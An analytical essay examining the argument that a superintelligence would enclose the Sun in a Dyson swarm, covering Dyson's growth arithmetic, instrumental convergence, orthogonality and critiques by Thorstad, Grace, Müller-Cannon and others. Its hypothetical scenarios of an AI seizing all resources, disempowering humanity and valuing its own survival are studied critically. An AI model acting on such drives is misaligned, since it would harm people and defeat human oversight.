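# Would a Superintelligence Use Every Available Resource? The Dyson-Sphere Argument Examined

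## The claim, its terms and its steps

The Dyson-sphere argument is that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would seek as much control over its surroundings as it could get, and would therefore soon capture all the energy and matter within reach, starting with the Sun. It comes up mostly in debates about the risks of advanced AI, but also in astronomy, where it bears on what alien technology should look like through a telescope. Epoch AI remarked in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that anyone who follows discussions of AI will run into some version of it, usually one in which Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around the Sun) arrive a few years after machines take over AI research.

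Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this example, along with a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, to show how strange a machine's aims could be. The pi machine starts in a data centre. More processors would let it calculate more digits, and processors need electricity and raw materials, so it builds power stations and factories. Eventually the energy available on Earth limits it. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as falls on Earth, so the machine puts collectors into orbit around the Sun, uses their power to make more collectors, and continues until hardly any sunlight gets past them. It does all this to calculate more digits of pi, without any instructions about the Sun or any hostility towards the people who depended on its light.

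### The terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all domains of interest. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have an aim that any sensible person would find pointless.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines an *agent*, roughly, as a system that has goals for and beliefs about the outside world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions hardly qualifies. A program that gives the model an objective, lets it draw up a plan and then carries out the plan comes much closer. Tarsney leaves open whether every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but thinks people will probably choose to build agents because agents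 can do work that people now get paid for.

An agent values its *final goals* for their own sake, and pursues *instrumental goals* because they help with the final ones. For the pi machine, digits are a final goal and electricity is an instrumental one. Two theses about these goals are central to the debate, and both are given here as Bostrom formulated them. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom credits the core of this thesis to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Orthogonality makes a superintelligence's final goals hard to predict, but instrumental convergence offers a way to predict part of its behaviour anyway.

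Much of the literature models the agent as an *expected-utility maximiser*. Such an agent assigns a number, its utility *u*, to every possible outcome, weighs each number by the probability that a given action leads to that outcome, and picks the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

Suppose the pi machine's utility is the number of digits it produces. It will prefer a plan with a one-half chance of 300 digits and otherwise none to a plan that yields 100 for certain, because the first plan averages 150. The word "maximiser" can mislead, because the agent maximises expected utility, and, as Tarsney points out, that definition is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. An agent that assigned 1 to every world in which a certain cup of coffee gets made and 0 to every other would still be an expected-utility maximiser. A goal like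 that, which a limited amount of resources satisfies fully or almost fully, is a *satiable* goal.

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. Bostrom's strongest claims about resource acquisition concern a superintelligent singleton, and he warns that competition between agents of similar power complicates the analysis.

A *Dyson sphere* is any structure that captures most of a star's light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in a 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. The workable form is a *Dyson swarm*, made up of many separate collectors on independent orbits. Films and novels tend to show a solid shell, which Dyson called mechanically impossible. Wright (2020) explains one reason in *Dyson Spheres*. A star exerts no net pull on a uniform shell around it, so without constant steering the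 shell would eventually drift into the star.

All the energy a swarm's collectors absorb must eventually leave as *waste heat*, infrared radiation that a distant telescope could pick up. The *Kardashev scale* ranks civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation commands the energy of a planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III the energy of a galaxy.

### The amounts of energy

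The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the reference values in the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), which the International Astronomical Union adopted so that astronomers would all use the same figures. Earth's share follows from geometry. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share is therefore

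π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

with *R* = 6.378 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. That is one part in 2.2 billion, or some 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Department of Energy (2016) gives practically the same figure, 173,000 terawatts.

Human energy use is far smaller still. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

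| Energy flow | Watts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |

Some writers use a continuous version of the Kardashev scale, following a suggestion by the astronomer Carl Sagan that Wright describes. Type 1 is 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type requires ten billion times more power. On this scale, humanity is at about 0.73, and a full Dyson sphere around the Sun would be slightly above 2.

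The Sun is attractive for its mass as well as its energy. It contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The essay *On eating the sun* stresses this because mass stores energy and could, in principle, provide computing capacity.

### The argument in five steps

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs like this:

1. A superintelligence will be an agent with goals about the world.
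2. More resources help with almost any goal, or else intelligence and selection themselves favour control.
3. The superintelligence will never have enough.
4. It can capture nearly all of the Sun's output at acceptable cost.
5. Delay costs it more than haste.

Therefore it will soon capture nearly everything within reach.

Step 2 contains two arguments for the same conclusion. According to the first, instrumental convergence, the agent wants resources because they help it achieve its final goal, whatever that goal may be. According to the second, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals, either any sufficiently intelligent agent will take control of its surroundings, or agents that expand will outlast and outnumber those that don't. Somebody can accept either argument and reject the other.

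Step 3 is the claim that a machine would never reach a point where more resources were of no use to it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished from his Twitter posts. If training leaves a machine with a jumble of a hundred goals, he reasons, at least one of them can probably always be served a little better by spending "one more erg of energy" (a ten-millionth of a joule). On this view, a slight but lasting preference for more is enough to lead a machine to enclose the Sun, even if it has no grand ambition.

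The word "acceptable" in step 4 matters because a project of this size seems to require far too many resources. The usual answer is that a swarm works while still incomplete, so the builder has to supply only the resources to start it. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which part of the energy from the first collectors goes into making more.

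Supporters of step 5 point to risk. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence would choose a plan that takes a week over one that takes a hundred years, all else being equal, because the faster plan has fewer chances to go wrong. Sunlight that isn't captured is also lost, and the Sun radiates as much energy in one second as humanity would use in about 640,000 years at the 2025 rate.

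Leaving out each step in turn shows what it contributes. Without step 1, a superintelligence may answer questions but pursue no goals. Without step 2, it has goals, but there is no general reason to expect it to want energy. Without step 3, it might stop after installing a few gigawatts of solar panels. Without step 4, it would capture all of the Sun's energy if it could, but it can capture only part. If only step 5 fails, it may still build the sphere, but a million years from now.

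The argument also has a strong and a weak version, which its wording tends to obscure. "A superintelligence will do this" can mean that every superintelligence will, or that at least one will if there are many. Yudkowsky defends the second. He identifies a hidden premise in his own essay, that *some* superintelligence will take all the sunlight, rather than all of them stopping at a few gigawatts. He compares this to human wealth, where some people stop working after their first million dollars but others, such as Elon Musk, continue.

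### Two conclusions drawn from it

First, a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in the dark. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy the builder could collect, but Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with no interest in life on Earth would not give up even that.

The second is about the night sky. If superintelligences have arisen elsewhere and behaved as the argument predicts, their stars should be faint in visible light and bright in the infrared, and whole galaxies might look that way. Wright reviewed the searches for galaxies full of Dyson spheres and reported no particularly good candidates. Among individual stars, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions seven red dwarfs with an unexplained excess of infrared that one could interpret as partially completed spheres. If none of these is artificial, either no alien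 superintelligences are within view or they don't behave as the argument predicts.

### Useful, pursued, maximised, used up quickly

Discussions of the argument often conflate four claims about resources, each stronger than the last. The first is that resources are *useful* to an agent. The second is that the agent *pursues* them. The third is that it *maximises* them, acquiring all the matter and energy it can reach, whereas another agent would acquire only enough for its purpose. The fourth is that it also *uses them up quickly*.

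Money is useful to a nurse on a monthly salary, whether she wants a bigger flat or wants to give to charity, and it would be useful even if she never tried to earn any. She does pursue it, since she turns up for her shifts and expects to be paid. But she does not maximise it. If she did, she would take every extra shift, leave nursing for whatever job paid best, and rob a bank whenever she was certain to get away with it. A nurse who did maximise money could still be a miser who gathers every penny she can and spends almost nothing for forty years, so the third claim does not imply the fourth.

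Most of this example comes from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the idea that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month and has plenty of uses for more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to escape, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents generally have several goals, so we can't conclude that an agent will do something just because it would serve one of them.

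Thorstad uses the point to separate two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal. The second, which Bostrom introduces with the word "implying", is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad considers the second harder to establish, and adds a third, that agents will pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This third claim does not involve speed. It is close to maximisation but not the same, since a machine could disempower humanity and still stop well short of enclosing the Sun.

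For the Sun, the first claim requires only that sunlight would help the pi machine calculate. A field of solar panels in a desert would satisfy the second. The third requires the full swarm at some point, however late. The fourth requires the full swarm soon, with the machine using the energy as it comes in.

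## Dyson's argument from growing energy use

In 1960, Dyson made the original scientific argument that intelligent beings would enclose their star. He based it on the arithmetic of growth, so it doesn't depend on what any of those beings wants, and it doesn't involve machine minds. Later writers gave a different reason for building the sphere, so support for his argument doesn't automatically carry over to theirs.

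### The 1960 paper

The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had recently proposed listening for radio signals from other stars, which works only if someone is transmitting. Dyson suggested also looking for heat, which any large user of energy gives off whether or not it is trying to communicate.

Dyson's premise came from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that populations grow until a shortage of resources stops them. Industry develops very quickly compared with the lifetime of a star, so any aliens we observe have probably existed for millions of years. Dyson considered it "a reasonable working hypothesis" that they had long since expanded to their Malthusian limits. Those limits ultimately depend on the supply of matter and energy. For beings in a solar system like ours, he took these to be the mass of Jupiter (about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms) and the Sun's entire energy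 output.

He then gave rough figures to show that using this much was "not absurd". Population and industry could grow by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years at 1% a year. Taking Jupiter apart would require about 10³⁷ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight.

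The infrared prediction follows from the size of the shell. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the Sun's output is about 340 watts per square metre. A surface that must radiate that much settles at about 278 kelvin (5 °C) and shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 microns. Dyson gave a temperature range of 200 to 300 kelvin. Earth's atmosphere happens to let through infrared light between 8 and 12 microns, so telescopes on the ground could search for such objects.

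### How much Dyson predicted

"I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system," Dyson wrote, only that it may have happened in others. But he concluded that, barring accidents, Malthusian pressure would eventually drive an intelligent species to some such use of its resources. He expected that within a few thousand years of industrialising, "any intelligent species" would be living in an artificial biosphere that completely surrounds its star. That seems to include us, so his conclusion comes close to the forecast he said he wasn't making.

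Dyson's practical proposal was much more modest. He asked astronomers to look for point sources of infrared, starting with visible stars if they couldn't scan the whole sky. A visible star might have only a partial sphere because its inhabitants had run short of accessible matter.

*Science* printed letters from three readers that July, along with Dyson's reply. According to *HISTORY*, a short note by the technologist Robert Bradbury (1999) on how the idea became garbled, a *Science News* reporter had called the structure a "ball", and physicists objected that such a ball could not be stable. Bradbury adds that Dyson was careful never to write "sphere". This is too generous to Dyson, since his paper does put Jupiter's mass into "a spherical shell revolving around the sun".

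In his reply, Dyson rejected the solid shell and made two other points, which Wright summarises. The infrared glow would not depend on how or why anyone built the swarm, and finding such a glow would not by itself prove that aliens exist. Because a swarm gives off the same waste heat whether it supports a crowded population or the pi machine, astronomers can reject the Malthusian argument and still search at 10 microns. But the claim that *every* industrial species ends up building a swarm does depend on the reasons for building one.

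Dyson's later comments don't settle how seriously he meant the 1960 paper. In 1966 he worked out how one might dismantle a planet, but in a 1998 interview for Web of Stories he said he "wasn't advocating that", only noting that aliens might have done it. He called the 1960 paper "a little joke" in 2003, then told students in Edinburgh in 2018 that its premise was "correct and uncontroversial". The paper is most useful as a guide to searching for aliens, and its forecast depends entirely on growth continuing.

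### The growth calculation

Anyone can redo the sum with current figures. If energy use starts at *P* and grows by a fraction *g* every year, it reaches the Sun's output *L* after

ln(*L* / *P*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

Humanity now uses roughly *P* = 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits *L* = 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. The ratio *L*/*P* is about 1.9 × 10¹³, and its natural logarithm is 30.6. Energy use would therefore match the Sun's output in about 3,070 years at 1% annual growth, or about 1,035 years at 3%.

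| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years until use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Years until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 9,070 | 30,600 |
| 1% | 70 years | 910 | 3,070 |
| 2% | 35 years | 460 | 1,540 |
| 3% | 23 years | 310 | 1,035 |
| 15% | 5 years | 65 | 220 |

Energy use has grown faster than Dyson's 1% a year, averaging 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026).

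By this calculation, the Sun's output is only 44 doublings away, and the starting point makes little difference. Dyson estimated human energy use at 10¹³ watts, half the figure used here, which adds only one doubling. His growth factor of 10¹² would have brought humanity to only about a fortieth of the Sun's output, but at 1% annual growth the rest takes less than 400 years. The crudeness of his inputs is therefore not a good objection to his argument.

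Dyson's conclusion depends on growth continuing through all 44 doublings, which the formula assumes. If energy use had grown by 1% a year for the past 3,000 years, all of humanity would have been using about two watts around 1000 BC, far less than the roughly 100 watts that one human body gives off at rest. So growth of 1% has never lasted for anything close to the period Dyson needed. *Xenology*, a book-length study of possible alien life, puts the early growth of human energy use at no more than about 0.3% a year. The fast growth has all come in the last few centuries, which is too short a period to be good evidence that it will continue for another 3,000 years.

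Heat also limits how far energy use can grow on Earth. Using energy there warms the planet, whatever the source, unless the energy was sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that this heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water after about 1,000 years of 1% growth, or 67 years of 15% growth. Their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, so the real limit would come somewhat sooner, and people would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. Beyond that point, further growth and most energy consumption have to happen in space. Dyson imagined aliens who had moved into their shell, but a population that preferred to stay on its planet would stop growing its energy use with about two-thirds of the doublings needed for a Dyson sphere still to go.

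### From living space to computing power

In 1964, four years after Dyson's paper, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they command, to estimate how strong their radio signals might be. A civilisation with only the energy Earth used at the time could not broadcast large amounts of information across the Galaxy in all directions, but one with a star's output might. Kardashev also did a version of Dyson's calculation and found that growth of 1% a year would bring Earth's energy use to the output of a star in 3,200 years and of a galaxy in 5,800.

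Kardashev's original scale was not quite the one people use now. As Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) points out, he defined Type I as a level close to what Earth had already reached, so humanity was Type I from the start. The idea that we have not yet reached Type I came later. But Kardashev's change of emphasis lasted. Dyson had treated energy as something a growing population needs, while Kardashev used it to measure how advanced a civilisation is, whatever the civilisation does with it.

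The idea of machine minds came from a separate argument, made in the mid-1960s by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. He called the result an ultraintelligent machine. As Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Good's argument is about machine design and has no premise about stars or energy.

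Robert Bradbury combined the two ideas in 1997 with the *matrioshka brain*, a star-sized computer named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of several Dyson swarms around a star, one inside another. The innermost swarm runs its computers on starlight and gives off waste heat, the next runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outwards.

Dropping the inhabitants also helped Bradbury answer an engineering objection. At a conference in 1985, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis had claimed that independent structures in space could intercept only 1% of a star's light. Bradbury suspected that Papagiannis was assuming something like small planets, heavy enough to provide gravity. He replied that people could perhaps be engineered to live without gravity, or "we can do away with the humans entirely" and use the matter for computing. A computer would not need a floor two metres thick.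 By 2001, according to Wright, Bradbury was arguing that collecting energy was reason enough to look for such structures, whether or not anyone lived in them.

In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss *Dyson Minds*, vast machine intelligences that would run on the energy of supermassive black holes. Such a black hole, when actively feeding, can be at least 26 billion times as luminous as the Sun. In their report on the meeting, Curtis and colleagues posit that such a mind "will seek the largest available energy gradient" in the universe, which they take to be the black hole at the centre of its galaxy.

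That sentence takes the place of population growth in Dyson's argument, but it is a different kind of claim. In Dyson's account, nobody has to want a sphere. Parents want children, the children want homes with heat and light, and after a few thousand years the star is surrounded. A single machine mind has no children, so its energy use keeps rising only if it keeps finding uses for more energy, which depends on its goals. The later version therefore needs the premises about goals and about never having enough, which Dyson did not need. If many machines copied themselves and competed for power, something like Malthusian population pressure would return, with copies in place of children, but the argument would then rest on competition rather than on what a superintelligence wants.

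The workshop report partly supports its premise by noting that computing has so far been an "elastic good", meaning that people keep finding new uses for it as it becomes more efficient. But this describes human customers, and Curtis and colleagues also describe minds that would choose differently. One sacrifices efficiency to hide from rivals. Another wants to think as a single coherent mind. Signals take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star, and much longer around a giant black hole, so this mind might keep its parts close together in a single ring and let most of the available power escape. Capturing more energy would slow thought across the whole mind, and how a mind would balance energy against speed depends on its aims.

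The two arguments also imply different speeds. Dyson's aliens need 3,000 years because he assumes growth of 1% a year. Predictions of a sphere within years or decades of superintelligence need a different basis for their timescale.

### Will growth continue?

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published another extrapolation in the same journal and year as Dyson's paper. They fitted a curve to past figures for world population, and it reached infinity on the date in their title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, cite the doomsday paper alongside a 2017 United Nations report, "The end of high fertility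 is near".

Birth rates fell furthest in rich countries, where food and energy were most plentiful. People there began having fewer children well before scarcity forced them to, whereas Malthus expected scarcity to be what limited population. Dyson's premise that a population grows until it runs short of resources has therefore failed, at least for one industrial species over a few generations.

Energy use still grew, because each person also used more. World population grew by about 1.5% a year between 1964 and 2024, which leaves roughly 0.6% of the 2.14% for growth per person. At 0.6% a year, growth per person alone would reach the Sun's output in about 5,000 years. Eight billion people sharing that output would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts each, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and it's hard to imagine what one person would do with so much. Dyson's argument doesn't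 need such high use per person, because his sphere would support more than 10²³ people at today's consumption per person. With a stable population, most of the human reasons for a sphere disappear, and computing is the obvious candidate to replace them.

Economic growth is a weaker reason to expect energy use to keep rising than it seems. The American economy grew by more than half between 2000 and 2024 while the country's total energy use stayed about level, partly because factories moved abroad. World energy use did grow, though more slowly than output. Defenders of the extrapolation can fairly add that output can't rise forever on a fixed energy supply unless the energy used per unit of output shrinks towards zero, but output may not rise forever.

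Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum made a more general criticism, proposing that civilisations which expand too quickly may collapse, while those that last expand slowly or not at all. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies that once machines can run an industry in space without much help, some expansion needs so few resources and is so useful that not every civilisation will refuse it. But the expansion he describes takes very little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and a civilisation could seed every star within 100 light-years by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. It could spread through the Galaxy without enclosing any star, so Dyson's conclusion about energy doesn't follow even if Ivliev is right that expansion is rational.

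*Xenology* suggested that a society might halt or reverse the growth of its energy use by switching from energy-intensive projects to information-intensive ones. AI has made this look less promising, because information-intensive projects now need their own power stations. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, its demand had been growing by 15% a year for five years, and it could equal all other electricity demand by about 2050. If total energy use grew by 15% a year, it would match the Sun's output in roughly 200 years.

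Nachtrieb and Smith's data are for data centres in general, so AI's own share was smaller. They also apply the 15% growth rate to all human energy use from the first day, although data centres account for a very small part of it. Correcting this changes the result surprisingly little, since data centres alone, growing by 15% a year from their 2024 level, would reach the Sun's output in about 260 years. As with Dyson's calculation, the result depends almost entirely on whether the rate holds, and Nachtrieb and Smith project two centuries of growth from five years of data. They name several things that could slow it, including electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data. Their central conclusion, that any sustained growth rate eventually exhausts the solar system, is correct, but whether growth can be sustained that long is disputed. Smith works at the rocket company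 Blue Origin, which has an interest in moving industry off the planet.

Some companies already plan to power AI from orbit. SpaceX has asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch a constellation of orbital data centres. Nachtrieb and Smith report that its application cites the move towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation as a main motivation. Ivliev puts the constellation at up to a million satellites, with about 120 kilowatts of computing on each first-generation satellite, and lists similar projects at Google and Blue Origin. A million such satellites would use 120 gigawatts, about 0.6% of present human energy use and three parts in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. In the long run, SpaceX envisions adding up to 1,000 terawatts a year with factories on the Moon. If that rate never increased, matching the Sun's output would take about 380 billion years.

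## Whether intelligence aims at control or fitness

Without population growth, Dyson's argument needs another explanation for why a machine would keep taking more energy. The goal-free half of step 2 offers two possible explanations, intelligence itself and natural selection. If either worked, it would apply to both the pi machine and a machine built to run a hospital. Both explanations assume that a superintelligence wants something.

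### Answering questions and pursuing goals

High intelligence doesn't by itself bring a drive for resources. A system could answer questions about science and engineering far better than any person, yet do nothing except read each question, compute, print an answer and stop. If somebody asked it how to surround the Sun with collectors, it would print a complete plan and wait for the next question, with no preference about whether anyone built them. Such a system would count as a superintelligence if it covered enough subjects, but it would never use more power than its owners supplied.

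Tarsney also makes the obvious reply that people will build agents anyway, because agents can do more of their work. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that this gives companies a reason to build goal-directed systems, but objects that "goal-directed" covers very different things. A thermostat is goal-directed in a weak sense. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A much more strongly goal-directed machine might keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding your house, paying for research and running a vast mining empire.

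Only a system close to an exact expected-utility maximiser would try to control the Sun. Such a maximiser, given a suitable goal, has a reason to control anything that affects the outcome, which could be nearly everything. Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems that make an outcome more likely in many situations but don't take every opportunity to bring it about. Exact maximisation needs more computation than any physical machine has, so every real agent, including humans, is a pseudo-agent to some degree. As an example of a weak pseudo-agent, she imagines a robot made entirely of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") that reliably tidies a house. It would not find strange new ways to make the house tidier, and none of its reflexes would lead it to redesign itself.

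Commercial pressure pushes such systems both towards the far end and away from it. Customers pay for results, but if maximisers do a lot of damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to stop short of them. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

An agent might also become a maximiser by making its preferences consistent. An agent that prefers apples to pears and also pears to apples can keep paying a small fee to swap one for the other and end up with the fruit it started with. It would do better with consistent preferences, so it has a reason to repair them. Grace doubts that repairs always help. Suppose an agent ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it notices a conflict between oranges and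 pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a circle. She concedes that most repairs would probably work better than this one, so her example shows only that nobody knows how fast, or how far, an inconsistent agent would turn itself into a maximiser.

In one of her scenarios, most of the demand in the economy is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That was reasonable to imagine in 2022, but AI companies have since put enormous effort into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so we shouldn't assume superintelligences will be passive. Still, an agent that spends a day working on software and then hands it over is very different from one that would use all the matter in the solar system to improve it.

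### What "intelligence" means

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They described the standard case for AI risk as combining the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligence is coming and would be beyond human control, and argued that "intelligence" means something different in each. Superintelligence involves *general* intelligence, which covers every human cognitive ability, including reflection on ethics and on one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. A machine with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and might well drop it.

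Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs. A machine that maximises paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It would therefore keep its goal, since doing so will nearly always lead to more of them. Häggström allows for exceptions under pressure. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the machine changes its goal, and offer to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then accept because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

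Müller and Cannon also asked why a machine built to win at Go could work out that it can't win while switched off, but never that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answers that the machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "fewer wins at Go", the idea is false, and a more intelligent machine is better at rejecting false ideas. He admits that the question seems less settled if there are objective moral facts for the machine to discover.

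Häggström's reply works for a machine that already has a definite final goal. It's less clear what it implies for Grace's pseudo-agents, which may not have a fixed standard to judge by. On either view, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want control. If Häggström is right, a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to keep one garden alive will keep pursuing only that goal, and if Müller and Cannon are right, one that wants control might reconsider and give it up.

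If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in general, then intelligence and control go together by definition, and anyone who buys a power station becomes more intelligent. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding complains that writers switch between this sense of the word and cognitive ability. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. So the claim that more intelligence means more control may be true of an agent together with its machines, but still leave open whether a clever agent with few machines would try to acquire more.

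### Universal intelligence

Several researchers have tried to replace the word with a formula. The best known formula comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned it into mathematics:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*

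Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which can be anything a computer program can describe, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which never exceeds 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it collects a lot of reward in one complicated environment and almost none in the others.

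The reward comes from the environment, so a high score measures success at goals the agent is given. Nothing in the formula favours control for its own sake. A simple environment could give the full reward to an agent that leaves everything alone and nothing to one that expands. Swapping the two rewards produces another environment with almost the same complexity, and so almost the same weight. An agent that always expanded would get the full reward in the second environment and nothing in the first, while the highest-scoring agent would do whatever each environment rewards.

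An agent with a high score would be extremely good at gaining control wherever control was useful, and supporters of the Dyson-sphere argument can say that control is nearly always useful in the real world. They may be right, but their argument then depends on instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what helps with most goals, not about the nature of intelligence.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the result depends on which abstract computer runs the programs, and that simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they contribute almost nothing to it. These defects matter for ranking two machines, but they don't help derive a desire for control from the formula.

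### Empowerment

Another measure, *empowerment*, does have control built in. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much an agent could affect what it will later observe. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would prefer to own one even if they have no plans to open a bottle, because it leaves them better prepared.

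The formula borrows from the theory of communication. Engineers define the *capacity* of a telephone line as the most information it can reliably carry. Treat an agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the message received, and empowerment is the capacity of the line between them:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*), taken over all ways of choosing the actions

*A* stands for the actions, *S* for the later observations, and *I* for the number of bits the observations carry about the actions. In a world without chance, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

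Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and looks five steps ahead. In the open it can end up on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. From a corner it can reach 21 squares, for about 4.4 bits. If walls surround it, it can reach only its own square and has zero bits of empowerment, a state Salge and colleagues compare to death.

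An agent that maximised empowerment would avoid corners, traps and its own destruction without being given a task, which looks like a way to seek power without a goal. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave, when they have no specific goal, as if they were maximising empowerment, but they add that research has not conclusively established this. Their hypothesis about how some organisms behave when they have no specific goal is also much weaker than the claim that anything intelligent must want control.

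Someone also has to choose what counts as an observation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in the formula, which selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control, and notes that an agent needn't care about the rest. A machine whose sensor covers one greenhouse and whose horizon is one hour would have no use for the Sun's total output. So although the formula seemed to need no goal, the choice of sensor and horizon can supply one.

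Keeping options open can also conflict with using resources. Suppose a machine has stored enough energy to carry out any one of 1,024 projects, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. Once it spends the energy on one of them, it loses those 10 bits. Empowerment measures what the agent *could* do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), discussing human power, describes the policy that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a situation, not a prediction of what anyone will do in it. Salge and colleagues point out a related limit for AI, which is that a machine that maximises empowerment won't move to a state with few options, even if that is the state you want.

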